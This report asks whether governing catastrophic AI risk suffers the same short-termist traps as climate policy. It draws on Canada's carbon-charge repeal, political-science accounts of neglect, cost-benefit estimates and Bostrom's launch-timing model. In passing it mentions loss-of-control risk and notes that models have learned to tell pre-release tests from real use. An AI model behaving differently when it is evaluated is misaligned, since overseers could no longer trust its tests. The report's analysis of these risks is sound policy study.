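# Whether governing advanced AI risk faces the same short-termist traps as climate policy

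## What makes climate policy short-sighted, and why AI is compared with it

Political short-termism means giving future costs and benefits less weight than they warrant. Climate policy is the standard example. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit arrives decades later, much of it to people not yet born. Several writers now argue that governments are making the same mistake with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which some of its developers describe as a possible cause of catastrophe. If the neglect has the same causes in both cases, policymakers can apply lessons from thirty years of climate pledges, agreements and laws to AI, but remedies borrowed from climate policy may not work if the causes differ.

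In March 2025 Canada's government cancelled a policy with this pattern of early costs and late benefits. Since 2019 a federal charge had raised the price of petrol, heating gas and other fuels in most provinces. It stood at C$80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and was due to reach C$170 by 2030. The new prime minister, Mark Carney, ended it at his cabinet's first meeting and said this would help with affordability (Global News, 2025, *Carney says consumer carbon price eliminated ‘immediately’*). An election campaign was about to begin, and the opposition planned to keep using the slogan "axe the tax" (Ritchie, 2025, *Prime Minister Mark Carney’s cabinet terminates consumer carbon price*).

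In its analysis of the repeal, published in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Schedule 2 to the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2025), the government expected lower fuel prices in the short term and higher costs from climate change in the long term. It estimated that Canada would forgo 12.57 million tonnes of emission cuts between 2025 and 2030, resulting in C$3.83 billion of damage. The climate benefit of keeping such a charge appears slowly even when the whole world acts. Romanzini-Bezerra and Maycock (2024), in *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation*, compared many runs of three climate models under deep emission cuts with runs under roughly the current commitments. Surface temperature trends took at least twenty years to separate clearly because natural variation hid the difference. The upper atmosphere responded within five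 to ten years, but only satellites would detect the change.

The repeal of Canada's consumer carbon price shows how benefits can arrive before costs, but it is less clear that the repeal was a mistake. Officials estimated that households would gain about C$19 billion in consumption over the same years, five times the climate damage. They also warned that ending the analysis in 2030 might overstate the short-term benefits, and they declined to give a net figure. Not everyone gained immediately, because the charge had funded a rebate. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025) lists the last payment as up to C$456 for a family of four. Roughly 85% of households earning under C$40,000 had received more from the rebate than they paid in the charge. Calling the decision short-termist also requires a judgement about how much weight the later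 costs deserved.

### Why governments neglect the future

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, the philosophers John and MacAskill sort the causes of short-termism by what a decision-maker lacks: knowledge, motivation or means. The epistemic causes, those involving knowledge, affect even officials who care about the future. Some of the resulting short-termism is rational, since distant benefits are less certain and so have a lower expected value, but some is bias. People react more strongly to a vivid danger than to a statistical trend, and voters can observe last year's economy but not the next decade's. John and MacAskill suggest that officials facing the new coronavirus may have assumed it would behave like SARS and MERS, instead of forecasting its course from its own rate of spread and fatality rate.

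The motivational causes of short-sighted policy are impatience, procrastination and partiality. People who favour themselves, their families and their communities necessarily favour their contemporaries over future generations. The institutional causes are the most numerous. Elections reward politicians for benefits that arrive before the next vote, and politicians depend on firms that also have short horizons. Official estimates of what a law will cost usually cover a decade at most. Governments also struggle to bind themselves, because the best policy to announce today can still be tempting to abandon when it is time to pay for it (economists call this time inconsistency).

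In *Governing for the Long Term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) names three hurdles a government must clear to impose a burden now for a benefit later, and tests them on the history of pensions in four countries. The first is electoral risk, which comes from the scarcity of voters' attention. The second is the difficulty of predicting long-term effects, which are complex. The third is having the institutional capacity to resist interest groups, which would rather take a larger share for themselves than strike a bargain that brings benefits later.

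That last hurdle explains a surprising difference in how the United States and Britain handled similar pension problems. In 1977 the United States adopted what was then its largest peacetime tax increase, worth more than 0.4% of national income a year at first, to keep its public pensions solvent for decades. In 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain mostly scheduled benefit cuts for future pensioners, some of which would take full effect only in 2010, even though Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and the American decision had to pass both houses of Congress. Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, argues that organised groups do look far ahead, but prefer to push a long-term problem onto somebody else. They accept the cost of solving it only when political institutions prevent this. So elections alone do not determine whether governments act for the long term. González-Ricoy,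 in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, makes the same point more generally. Democracies differ widely in how much debt they accumulate and how well they keep their forests, and elections cannot explain these differences because all democracies hold them.

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, starts from the problem rather than the government. A long problem, in Hale's term, is one whose causes and effects span more than one human generation. In an interview with Maertens (2024), in *Governing long problems*, Hale described three barriers to governing one:

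- *Shadow interests*: the people with most at stake do not exist yet, so they cannot press for action and depend on others to guess what they would want.
- *Institutional lag*: laws and organisations have to be durable to have any effect, but the problem goes on changing and they cease to fit it.
- *The early action paradox*: governments have to act before the effects arrive, when the danger is still uncertain and few voters are thinking about it. Opponents of action thrive in those conditions.

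The paradox continues after the first success. *Hale on why climate stability advocates are often confounded* (2024) reproduces a passage from Hale's book saying that supporters of a long-sighted policy have to defend their gains permanently, while "it only takes one victory by opponents to block them". Canada's fuel charge, for example, lasted six years.

The three accounts cover much of the same ground under different names.

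| Cause of neglect | John and MacAskill | Jacobs | Hale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor knowledge of distant effects | Epistemic | Prediction | Early action paradox (uncertainty) |
| Voters attend to the near term | Institutional (elections) | Electoral risk | Early action paradox (low salience) |
| Organised groups defend present interests | Institutional (dependence on firms) | Institutional capacity | Early action paradox (obstruction) |
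| The people affected are absent | Motivational (partiality) | – | Shadow interests |
| Policies fail over time | Institutional (broken promises) | – | Institutional lag (outdated rules) |

The bottom row contains two concerns that conflict. John and MacAskill worry that governments change course too easily. Hale shares that worry but also worries that rules change too slowly, and making a law hard to repeal eases the first problem but worsens the second. Together these causes can produce a short-termist trap, in which decision-makers keep postponing action that would be worth its cost because the costs come early and the benefits late.

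### Free-riding and reasonable doubt

Free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit such as a stable climate while leaving others to pay for it, also produces inaction that looks like short-termism. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so when Canada emits a tonne less, most of the benefit goes to people outside Canada. Even a country of perfectly patient voters might therefore scrap its carbon price and hope that other countries kept theirs. Short-termism can also occur without free-riding. A single world government would have no other country to free-ride on, but if it faced an election every four years, it could still postpone the costs of cutting emissions.

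Short-termism and collective action problems are easy to confuse, and John and MacAskill list the second among the institutional causes of the first. Jacobs separates them more clearly by distinguishing *who* bears a policy's burdens from *when* they bear them. The two problems need different remedies. A parliamentary committee for future generations is meant to make a government plan further ahead, but it does nothing about a rival country that refuses to cut emissions. A tariff could put pressure on that country without making anyone plan further ahead. With AI, the worry that corresponds to the rival's refusal is racing, where a company or country becomes less cautious in order to reach a capability before a rival does.

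The other is reasonable doubt about the size of the risk. Waiting can be right. González-Ricoy notes that if future generations will be richer than the present one, leaving them more of the bill may be fair, and that money spent on prevention could have earned a return elsewhere. The charge of short-termism is strongest where an investment passes even after allowing for this. González-Ricoy's example is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus from 2008, in which a carbon tax of $27 per ton, rising to $90 by 2050, paid for itself in avoided losses after discounting future benefits at 4% a year. A government that accepts those figures and still refuses the tax cannot plead prudence. (It might still plead that other countries would not follow, which is free-riding again.)

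### Advanced AI and its catastrophic risks

This report concerns general-purpose AI, in which a single model can write text and computer code, analyse images and do many other tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. Companies build them with enormous amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

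Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses. The comparison with climate change mostly concerns two dangers from these categories, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means using a model to do great harm, for instance to attack computer networks or develop a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems begin to act outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. The most extreme outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

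The likelihood of any of this is much less settled than the physics of warming. The Ethics Centre reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20%. The same article contrasts AI with climate change, which scientists can track with thermometers, satellites and ice cores. Testing a model before release gives weaker evidence, and such tests have become less reliable as models have learned to distinguish them from real use.

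Bengio and colleagues describe the result as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Delay in acting on AI is therefore poor evidence of short-termism by itself. A better test is whether the same government would act on equally uncertain warnings if the harm were due before the next election. If it would, it is waiting because the harm is further off.

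### The argument from analogy

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Climate policy is short-sighted because its costs come early and its benefits late, because the benefits are uncertain, because the people who would gain have little voice, and because organised interests resist while institutions adapt slowly.
2. The governance of advanced AI shares these features.
3. So governments will fail on AI as they have on climate, unless their institutions change.

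The three accounts support Premise 1 well, but the premise leaves out free-riding. If free-riding was the main cause of climate policy's failures, AI could share every feature on the list and still turn out differently. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails, since racing might lead even governments with excellent foresight to neglect AI risk.

Most of the dispute is over premise 2, and the people who compare AI with climate change do not all mean the same thing by it. A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, calls AI "climate change on steroids". Its author, who studies how energy transitions affect workers, finds three similarities: both risks are existential even if the probability is small, both are global, and both could be irreversible. The essay takes from the climate economist Martin Weitzman the point that a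 small chance of catastrophe can justify strong policy, so uncertainty alone does not justify waiting. The author also observes that the United States has not adopted many well-designed climate policies, and fears the same will happen with AI policy. Only this last point bears on short-termism, since the three similarities concern the danger itself, and the essay does not isolate why the policies were not adopted. The essay also acknowledges that some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years, whereas the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away. This difference counts against premise 2, because on that timing AI would not be a long problem in Hale's sense.

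Josephine Schwab, who has worked on both climate and AI governance, comes closer to the argument as stated. In *Governing the Unprecedented*, Schwab lists scientific uncertainty, uneven distribution of risk, free-rider problems, misaligned incentives and political inertia as difficulties that are returning "almost identically" in AI. This is the broadest version of premise 2, and it combines causes that the political science discussed earlier treats separately. Political scientist Peter Katzenstein's *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower comparison, treating both as cases that mix calculable risk with uncertainty that nobody can reduce to probabilities. This supports the parallel on prediction but does not address elections or interest groups.

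Other comparisons disagree about basic facts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts AI as harder to govern partly because it involves more diverse actors than climate change does. A climate campaigner writing in *Notes from the other existential risk* sees billions of emitters, but only a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter. The comparisons also disagree about the cost of acting. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, predicted that AI safety would cost little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the world's energy system. The campaigner replies, in effect, that the larger loss would be the benefits claimed for AI, such as curing cancer, which nobody ever claimed for fossil fuels. If the 2023 essay is right, governing AI avoids much of the early cost that makes climate policy hard.

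A more practical objection is that the parallels may be sound but not useful. A reader who works on climate, responding to Schwab's post *What AI governance can learn from climate* on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with many of the parallels but saw few that anyone could act on. The reader took them mainly as further evidence that societies handle fast-moving, politicised problems badly.

Schwab agreed that the article described the problem more than it proposed solutions, and offered three lessons. Governments could make specific capability tests legally binding, so that a model that crosses a threshold cannot be deployed. Any international agreement should impose serious consequences for leaving, which the Paris climate agreement of 2015 did not. And campaigners should work through political channels that climate groups and others have already built.

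The reply only partly answers the objection. The positive model for both the thresholds and the exit costs is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals destroying the ozone layer, so climate policy serves mostly as a warning. Schwab also admits that thresholds are hard to set while the technology is changing so quickly. Exit costs address countries that would rather let others do the work. They would help against short-termism only if they took effect soon and visibly enough for a government facing an election to care.

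## When the harm arrives, and whether people alive today gain from the risk

Carbon dioxide does its damage slowly and over a very long time. The people who burned the first coal of the Industrial Revolution did not live to see the result, and Hale told Maertens that a good part of the carbon dioxide from that coal is still in the atmosphere and still changing the climate. The effects of warming will last thousands of years, according to the publisher's summary of Hale's book on long problems (2024).

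Many experts who worry about AI give much closer dates. Hinton's estimate covers the next thirty years, and the experts mentioned in the Resources essay give a timescale of several years. If they are right, most of the people who decide how to govern AI would live to suffer the consequences.

### Is AI a long problem?

If those dates are right, cause and effect would fall within one generation, so AI would not be a long problem in Hale's sense. A company could train a dangerous model one year and lose control of it the next. The label would fit if it counted how long effects last, since extinction is permanent, but it would then also cover a nuclear war next week. The barrier Hale calls shadow interests would also matter less, because a catastrophe in the 2030s would harm people who can already vote, lobby and sue.

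Slower forecasts weaken this conclusion. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* collects several. In a 2022 survey, machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2059 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The philosophers Joseph Carlsmith and Toby Ord looked further ahead. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be feasible to build AI systems that can plan, strategise and outperform humans in important domains, and Ord gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. These forecasts date from 2020 to 2022, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The average person alive today has about forty years left, so would probably see 2059 and narrowly miss 2070. Of these dates, only Ord's is late enough that the harm would fall mainly on people not yet born.

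Even if an AI catastrophe were a century away, the risk would differ from that of carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in 2100. An AI catastrophe in 2120 would probably be caused by a model released long after today's, which a government in 2110 could still forbid. Preparation, such as safety research and treaties, would take a long time, but later generations could make up for some of the earlier neglect. They have much less chance of making up for carbon already in the air.

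Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade if it is spread evenly. The risk in the early decades would be lower if advanced AI is far off, but probably not zero.

### Paying for a reward that comes late

It should be easier to persuade people to pay for their own safety than for someone else's. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) tested this with real money in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Players in groups of six were each given €40. Over ten rounds, they could keep the money or pay some of it into a climate account, which funded an advertising campaign on climate change. If a group paid in €120, half its total, each player was guaranteed another €45. If it fell short, the players had a 90% chance of losing that extra money.

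Some groups of players received the €45 the next day and others seven weeks later. In a third version, the researchers instead spent the money on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide for decades. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) reports the results. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, describes a later experiment that repeated the next-day and tree-planting versions in Australia with 180 people and the same target in dollars.

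| What a successful group secured | Jacquet and colleagues: groups that succeeded | Average paid in | Hurlstone and colleagues: groups that succeeded | Average paid in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 | 9 of 10 | $117 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 | – | – |
| Trees for later generations | 0 of 11 | €57 | 2 of 10 | $77 |
| Trees, after reading messages about legacy | – | – | 7 of 10 | $105 |

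The tree-planting groups failed less completely than it appears. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) reports that one of them reached €116. The players were also anonymous and couldn't reward or punish each other, which probably made them less generous. In the Australian experiment, short texts about death, the helplessness of future people and the sacrifices of past generations restored most of the cooperation. But those players had a signed promise that a charity would plant the trees, and governments can rarely offer future generations anything so certain.

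The tree version both moved the benefit into the distant future and gave it to other people. In the cash versions, a player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group ended with €65, against about €40 if nobody paid. With trees, the same player ended with €20 instead of €40. The seven-week version changed only the delay and had a smaller effect. With ten groups in each version, its drop from seven successes to four could easily be chance.

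A danger to people alive today is closer to the experiment's cash versions, so the results give some reason to expect more cooperation on AI than on climate. They don't justify expecting seven successes in ten, because the players knew the target and faced a 90% chance of loss. Paying €20 to protect €45 makes sense for a selfish player only when the chance of loss is above 44%, and most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are far lower. The selfish case for preventing one therefore depends on people having much more to lose than the players did.

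### What prevention is worth to people alive today

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on preventing a death when they assess safety rules, about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person in the US, about $85,000. However, that sum covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years. If the danger comes once, in the next ten or twenty years, the sum works out at 5 to 10% of income each year until then.

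That would be the right amount to spend only if spending removed the whole risk. To allow for partial success, Jones models a person who divides income between consumption now and reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of the period. The person should go on spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

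*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Jones puts deliberately low numbers into the formula. Jones assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending 1% more lowers it by 0.01% of its level (an effectiveness of 0.01), and that remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP.

The full model gives higher figures. In the main case, the risk is 1% and comes ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate a quarter. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with random inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. On average, the best level was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly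 where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. These runs gave no weight to future generations. When Jones counted as many future people as there are people alive today, the average rose to 18.4%.

The 65% figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it should not be read as the probability that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified. The range for how well spending works is close to a guess. It runs from no effect to removing nearly all the avoidable risk by spending a year's GDP. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, and Jones does not say what it would buy. But the calculation does show that a selfish and reasonably patient population could want much more prevention than it has. The same argument is weaker for climate. Jones reduces the value of life for each year before the danger arrives, because people will have fewer years left to lose. If the danger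 were forty years away, the 40-year-old in the model would have none left.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion by considering a list of measures governments could fund. They combine the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, counting any event that kills at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in such an event in the next decade at about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They estimate that a prevention programme would cost less than $400 billion and assume it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

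That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays all the costs at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which alone exceeds the programme's cost.

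Little of that bill is for AI. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion in costs, of which nearly all is for pandemic defences and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. By their valuation, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. That is much easier to justify than Jones's 1% of GDP, though both depend on a judgement about what the money would achieve.

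### Leaving future generations out of the argument

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future deserves high moral priority. Its best-known argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of good future lives, and so would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on this argument, because many people do not accept that it would be a great loss if future people never existed, and because the argument demands too much. If the loss is overwhelming, even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice. A government that followed the argument consistently might pay scientists to abandon mildly risky research, or cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation, and voters would remove that government.

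Shulman and Thornley add that governments would lose little by relying only on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That analysis would already justify funding the best ways of preventing extinction, because they also save many living people cheaply, and spending beyond that would bring steeply diminishing returns.

Longtermists can reply that their view need not lead to extreme demands. A government can believe that foreigners matter as much as its own citizens without taxing its citizens into poverty to help them, and it could limit what it does for the future in the same way. Some reasons to care about extinction also do not depend on counting future lives, such as a duty not to be the generation that ends what thousands of earlier ones handed down. These replies answer the charge of extremism, but they do not give a budget official a figure for how much risk reduction a billion dollars has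 to buy, as cost-benefit analysis does. At present levels of spending, the dispute has little practical effect because both sides want governments to do more.

### Why neglect can persist even when voters would benefit

Weak individual incentives may explain why democracies are not already doing enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, even if prevention would be well worth it for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley point out that many people would benefit from a safer world, but almost nobody has a personal interest in working for one, because a campaigner bears a large part of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. They think politicians lack incentives too, as with climate policy in earlier decades, because few voters know about the risks.

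The timing of elections adds to this. A risk of 1% over a decade, if spread evenly, is about 0.4% over a four-year term. A government that ignores it will therefore reach the next election without a catastrophe more than 99 times in 100, and can spend the money saved on something else. Its successor will face the same odds. Voters lose as a result, even though they are the same people throughout, because they are exposed to the risk for the whole decade while each government considers only its own term.

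AI policy shares this ordinary electoral short-termism with climate policy. On the faster forecasts, it mostly avoids the second obstacle, which is that the beneficiaries do not yet exist. The difference affects the choice of remedy. Hale told Maertens about institutions that speak for future people, such as the commissioner for future generations in Wales, and others that protect long-term goals from short-term pressure, such as independent central banks. If the danger from AI is ten years away, governing it requires the second kind of institution more than the first.

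### Passing the bill to the next generation

So far the interests of living and future people have coincided. They conflict in the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's account of climate change, a problem Gardiner calls intergenerational buck-passing. Suppose each generation controls emissions while it is in charge, enjoys the cheap energy, and dies before most of the damage arrives. It will then emit too much even if it understands the harm perfectly and every country cooperates. The next generation inherits a warmer world and cannot bargain with the dead or punish them. Its own restraint would mainly help its successors, so it also emits too much, and the damage passed on grows. Hurlstone and colleagues call the same conflict the "tragedy of the horizon", a phrase from a 2015 speech by Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England.

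An AI catastrophe within thirty years would not fit Gardiner's pattern, because the generation that took the risk would also die of it. That generation would also receive much of the benefit if things went well. Advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, and somebody who is 70 today would benefit only if it came soon. Future people would lose little if these advances were delayed by some decades, because they would inherit them anyway, but extinction would prevent them from existing. Present people might therefore accept a risk that their descendants would refuse. On the slowest forecasts, something closer to Gardiner's pattern could return, with each generation enjoying more capable AI and leaving the hard safety problems to the next.

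### How much risk might a selfish generation accept?

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. The two papers are compatible because the earlier one is about whether to build AI, and the later one is about how much to spend on safety once somebody is building it.

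In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that whether people alive today gain from the risk depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. Economists describe this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, and at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

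A simplified calculation illustrates the effect for a person with forty years left to live, using the value of life from Jones's 2025 paper and no discounting. It assumes that AI either kills everyone or immediately makes everyone ten times richer, and that incomes stay the same without AI. The results are the highest extinction risks such a person would accept, not the cutoffs in Jones's paper.

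| Risk aversion | Ten times richer | Ten times richer, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 67% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 10% | 55% |

Wealth alone justifies much less risk when people are more risk-averse. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 18%. Halving death rates doubles the years a person can expect to live, and in this calculation an extra year is worth as much as any other. So the case for taking the risk depends mainly on whether AI would lengthen lives.

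### Bostrom's argument for launching fairly soon

Bostrom bases his argument on the longer lives that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make possible. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

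In the simplest model, people live another forty years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success only raised life expectancy from forty years to sixty, the risk would have to be below 33%.

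This compares launching now with never launching. Waiting might be better than either, because researchers could use the time to make the system safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at about 2.5% a year. The best moment to launch is when the safety gained from waiting another year no longer makes up for the deaths during that year. If the risk falls by 10% a year, that moment comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%. Bostrom's formula gives these waiting times:

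| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Slower safety research does not always justify a longer wait. People who will die anyway may as well take the gamble if waiting barely reduces the risk, and they do not need to wait long if it soon reduces the risk a lot.

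Bostrom adds that the wait should be longer if people care less about distant years, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that their impatience makes them want it sooner. It should also be longer if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. In a more elaborate version of his model, safety work goes fastest just after a system becomes ready, because researchers can then study the system itself. In that case, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

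### Objections to the timing model

Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years after any launch that does not kill everyone, but an AI might leave people alive without curing ageing. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of producing such long lives, and otherwise left life expectancy at forty years, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 77%. With a 1% chance, it would fall to 25%, which is still high but below the risk that some critics of AI development expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom criticises for proposing a global ban, regard disaster as almost certain. If they are right and safety research barely helps, never launching is also the best choice in Bostrom's own model.

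Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer launch.

An average also hides disagreement among people alive today. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so on Bostrom's account they should usually prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people should. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would bring the launch date forward. But a company or government that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody, including people who had refused it. Raising average life expectancy does not give anyone the right to do that, just as a surgeon may not operate without the patient's consent.

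Bostrom does not claim that the model settles policy. He leaves the interests of possible future people to later work, and his warnings about badly designed pauses are not part of the calculation. In a 2003 paper, he showed that from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

### When living and future people disagree

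People alive today and a planner who cared only about humanity's long-term survival could favor very different launch dates. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone and research cuts this risk by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, people alive today do best by waiting eight months. The planner would ignore individual deaths during the wait but would worry about other causes of extinction. Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war together at about 3% over the next century. With that figure in the same kind of calculation, the planner would wait about forty years, until the risk from AI had fallen to roughly 0.3%. By then, at the death rate Bostrom assumes, 63% of the people alive today would be dead.

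Safety research might stop producing such steady gains long before forty years have passed, so the figure should not be read as a forecast. The calculation still shows that the two groups disagree once the remaining risk is low enough for the living to accept but far too high for anyone thinking about the next thousand years. Both would refuse to launch at a risk of 50% if research could reduce it quickly, and both gain from any safety work that causes no delay, including the kind of spending Jones considers.

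In the model, a government that chose the eight months would be serving its current citizens, so the usual complaint that it had sacrificed their future for the next election would not apply. It would be favouring them over their descendants, and better forecasts or longer terms of office would not change that choice. Gardiner sees a similar conflict between generations in climate change, although protecting descendants from AI risk would require the living to give up years of life rather than cheap energy.

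Procrastination could also keep advanced AI from ever being launched. Bostrom describes a world in which the people in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades. When the date arrives, a new group is in charge and has its own reasons to wait, so each generation dies without the cures AI could have brought. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but sees more danger of it if a single company or an international body controlled the timing.

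## Which costs and benefits voters can see

Voters see the taxes that pay for a flood wall, but not the flood it prevents. People who receive money after a flood, by contrast, know what the government did for them. Voters can therefore fail to reward prevention even when the danger is close and the people it would protect are alive to vote. This is part of what Hale calls the early action paradox.

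### What American voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from disaster spending in the United States. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) matched results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in the country's 3,141 counties. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

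The study compared each county with itself across elections and allowed for national swings, so a county that always received a lot of money and always voted the same way would not distort the result. Where relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain in votes.

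Yet preparedness spending saved several times what it cost. Spending 1% more over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.1%. Disasters caused an average of $47 billion of damage per cycle, so the reduction saved $49 million, or about $7 for every dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the return at about $15 when they included later years, using a 4% annual discount rate and assuming that the works lost 6% of their value each year. Their standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 around the $7 figure, and new projects would probably return less than past ones if officials had already chosen the most urgent.

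Short memories do not explain the data well. Spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years, and preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term still won no votes. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, while relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no visible effect on their votes. Almost all preparedness spending also helps whole communities rather than individuals. Impatience may still play a part, since even a finished flood wall is useful only when the next flood comes. But the results suggest that preventing a danger would not become popular just because the danger was near, as it is in the faster AI forecasts.

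Voters seem to care about preparedness when asked. In a national survey experiment, *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's summary of that work, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically assume the opposite. The two findings are compatible because a survey draws people's attention to preparedness, which an election usually does not.

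If lack of attention is the obstacle, politicians could do something about it. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats' share of the vote changed by 1.9% more in their favour in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme had helped to limit.

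### Visible costs in climate and AI policy

In climate policy, the most visible cost comes from the policy. Drivers in Canada paid the carbon charge every time they filled up, while its effect on the climate would have taken decades to appear. With AI, many of the visible harms come from the industry. Residents worry that a new data centre will raise their electricity bills and use up their water, workers worry about their jobs, and parents worry about what chatbots do to children. Restricting AI can therefore offer voters relief from something they already dislike, whereas restricting carbon usually means raising the price of something they buy.

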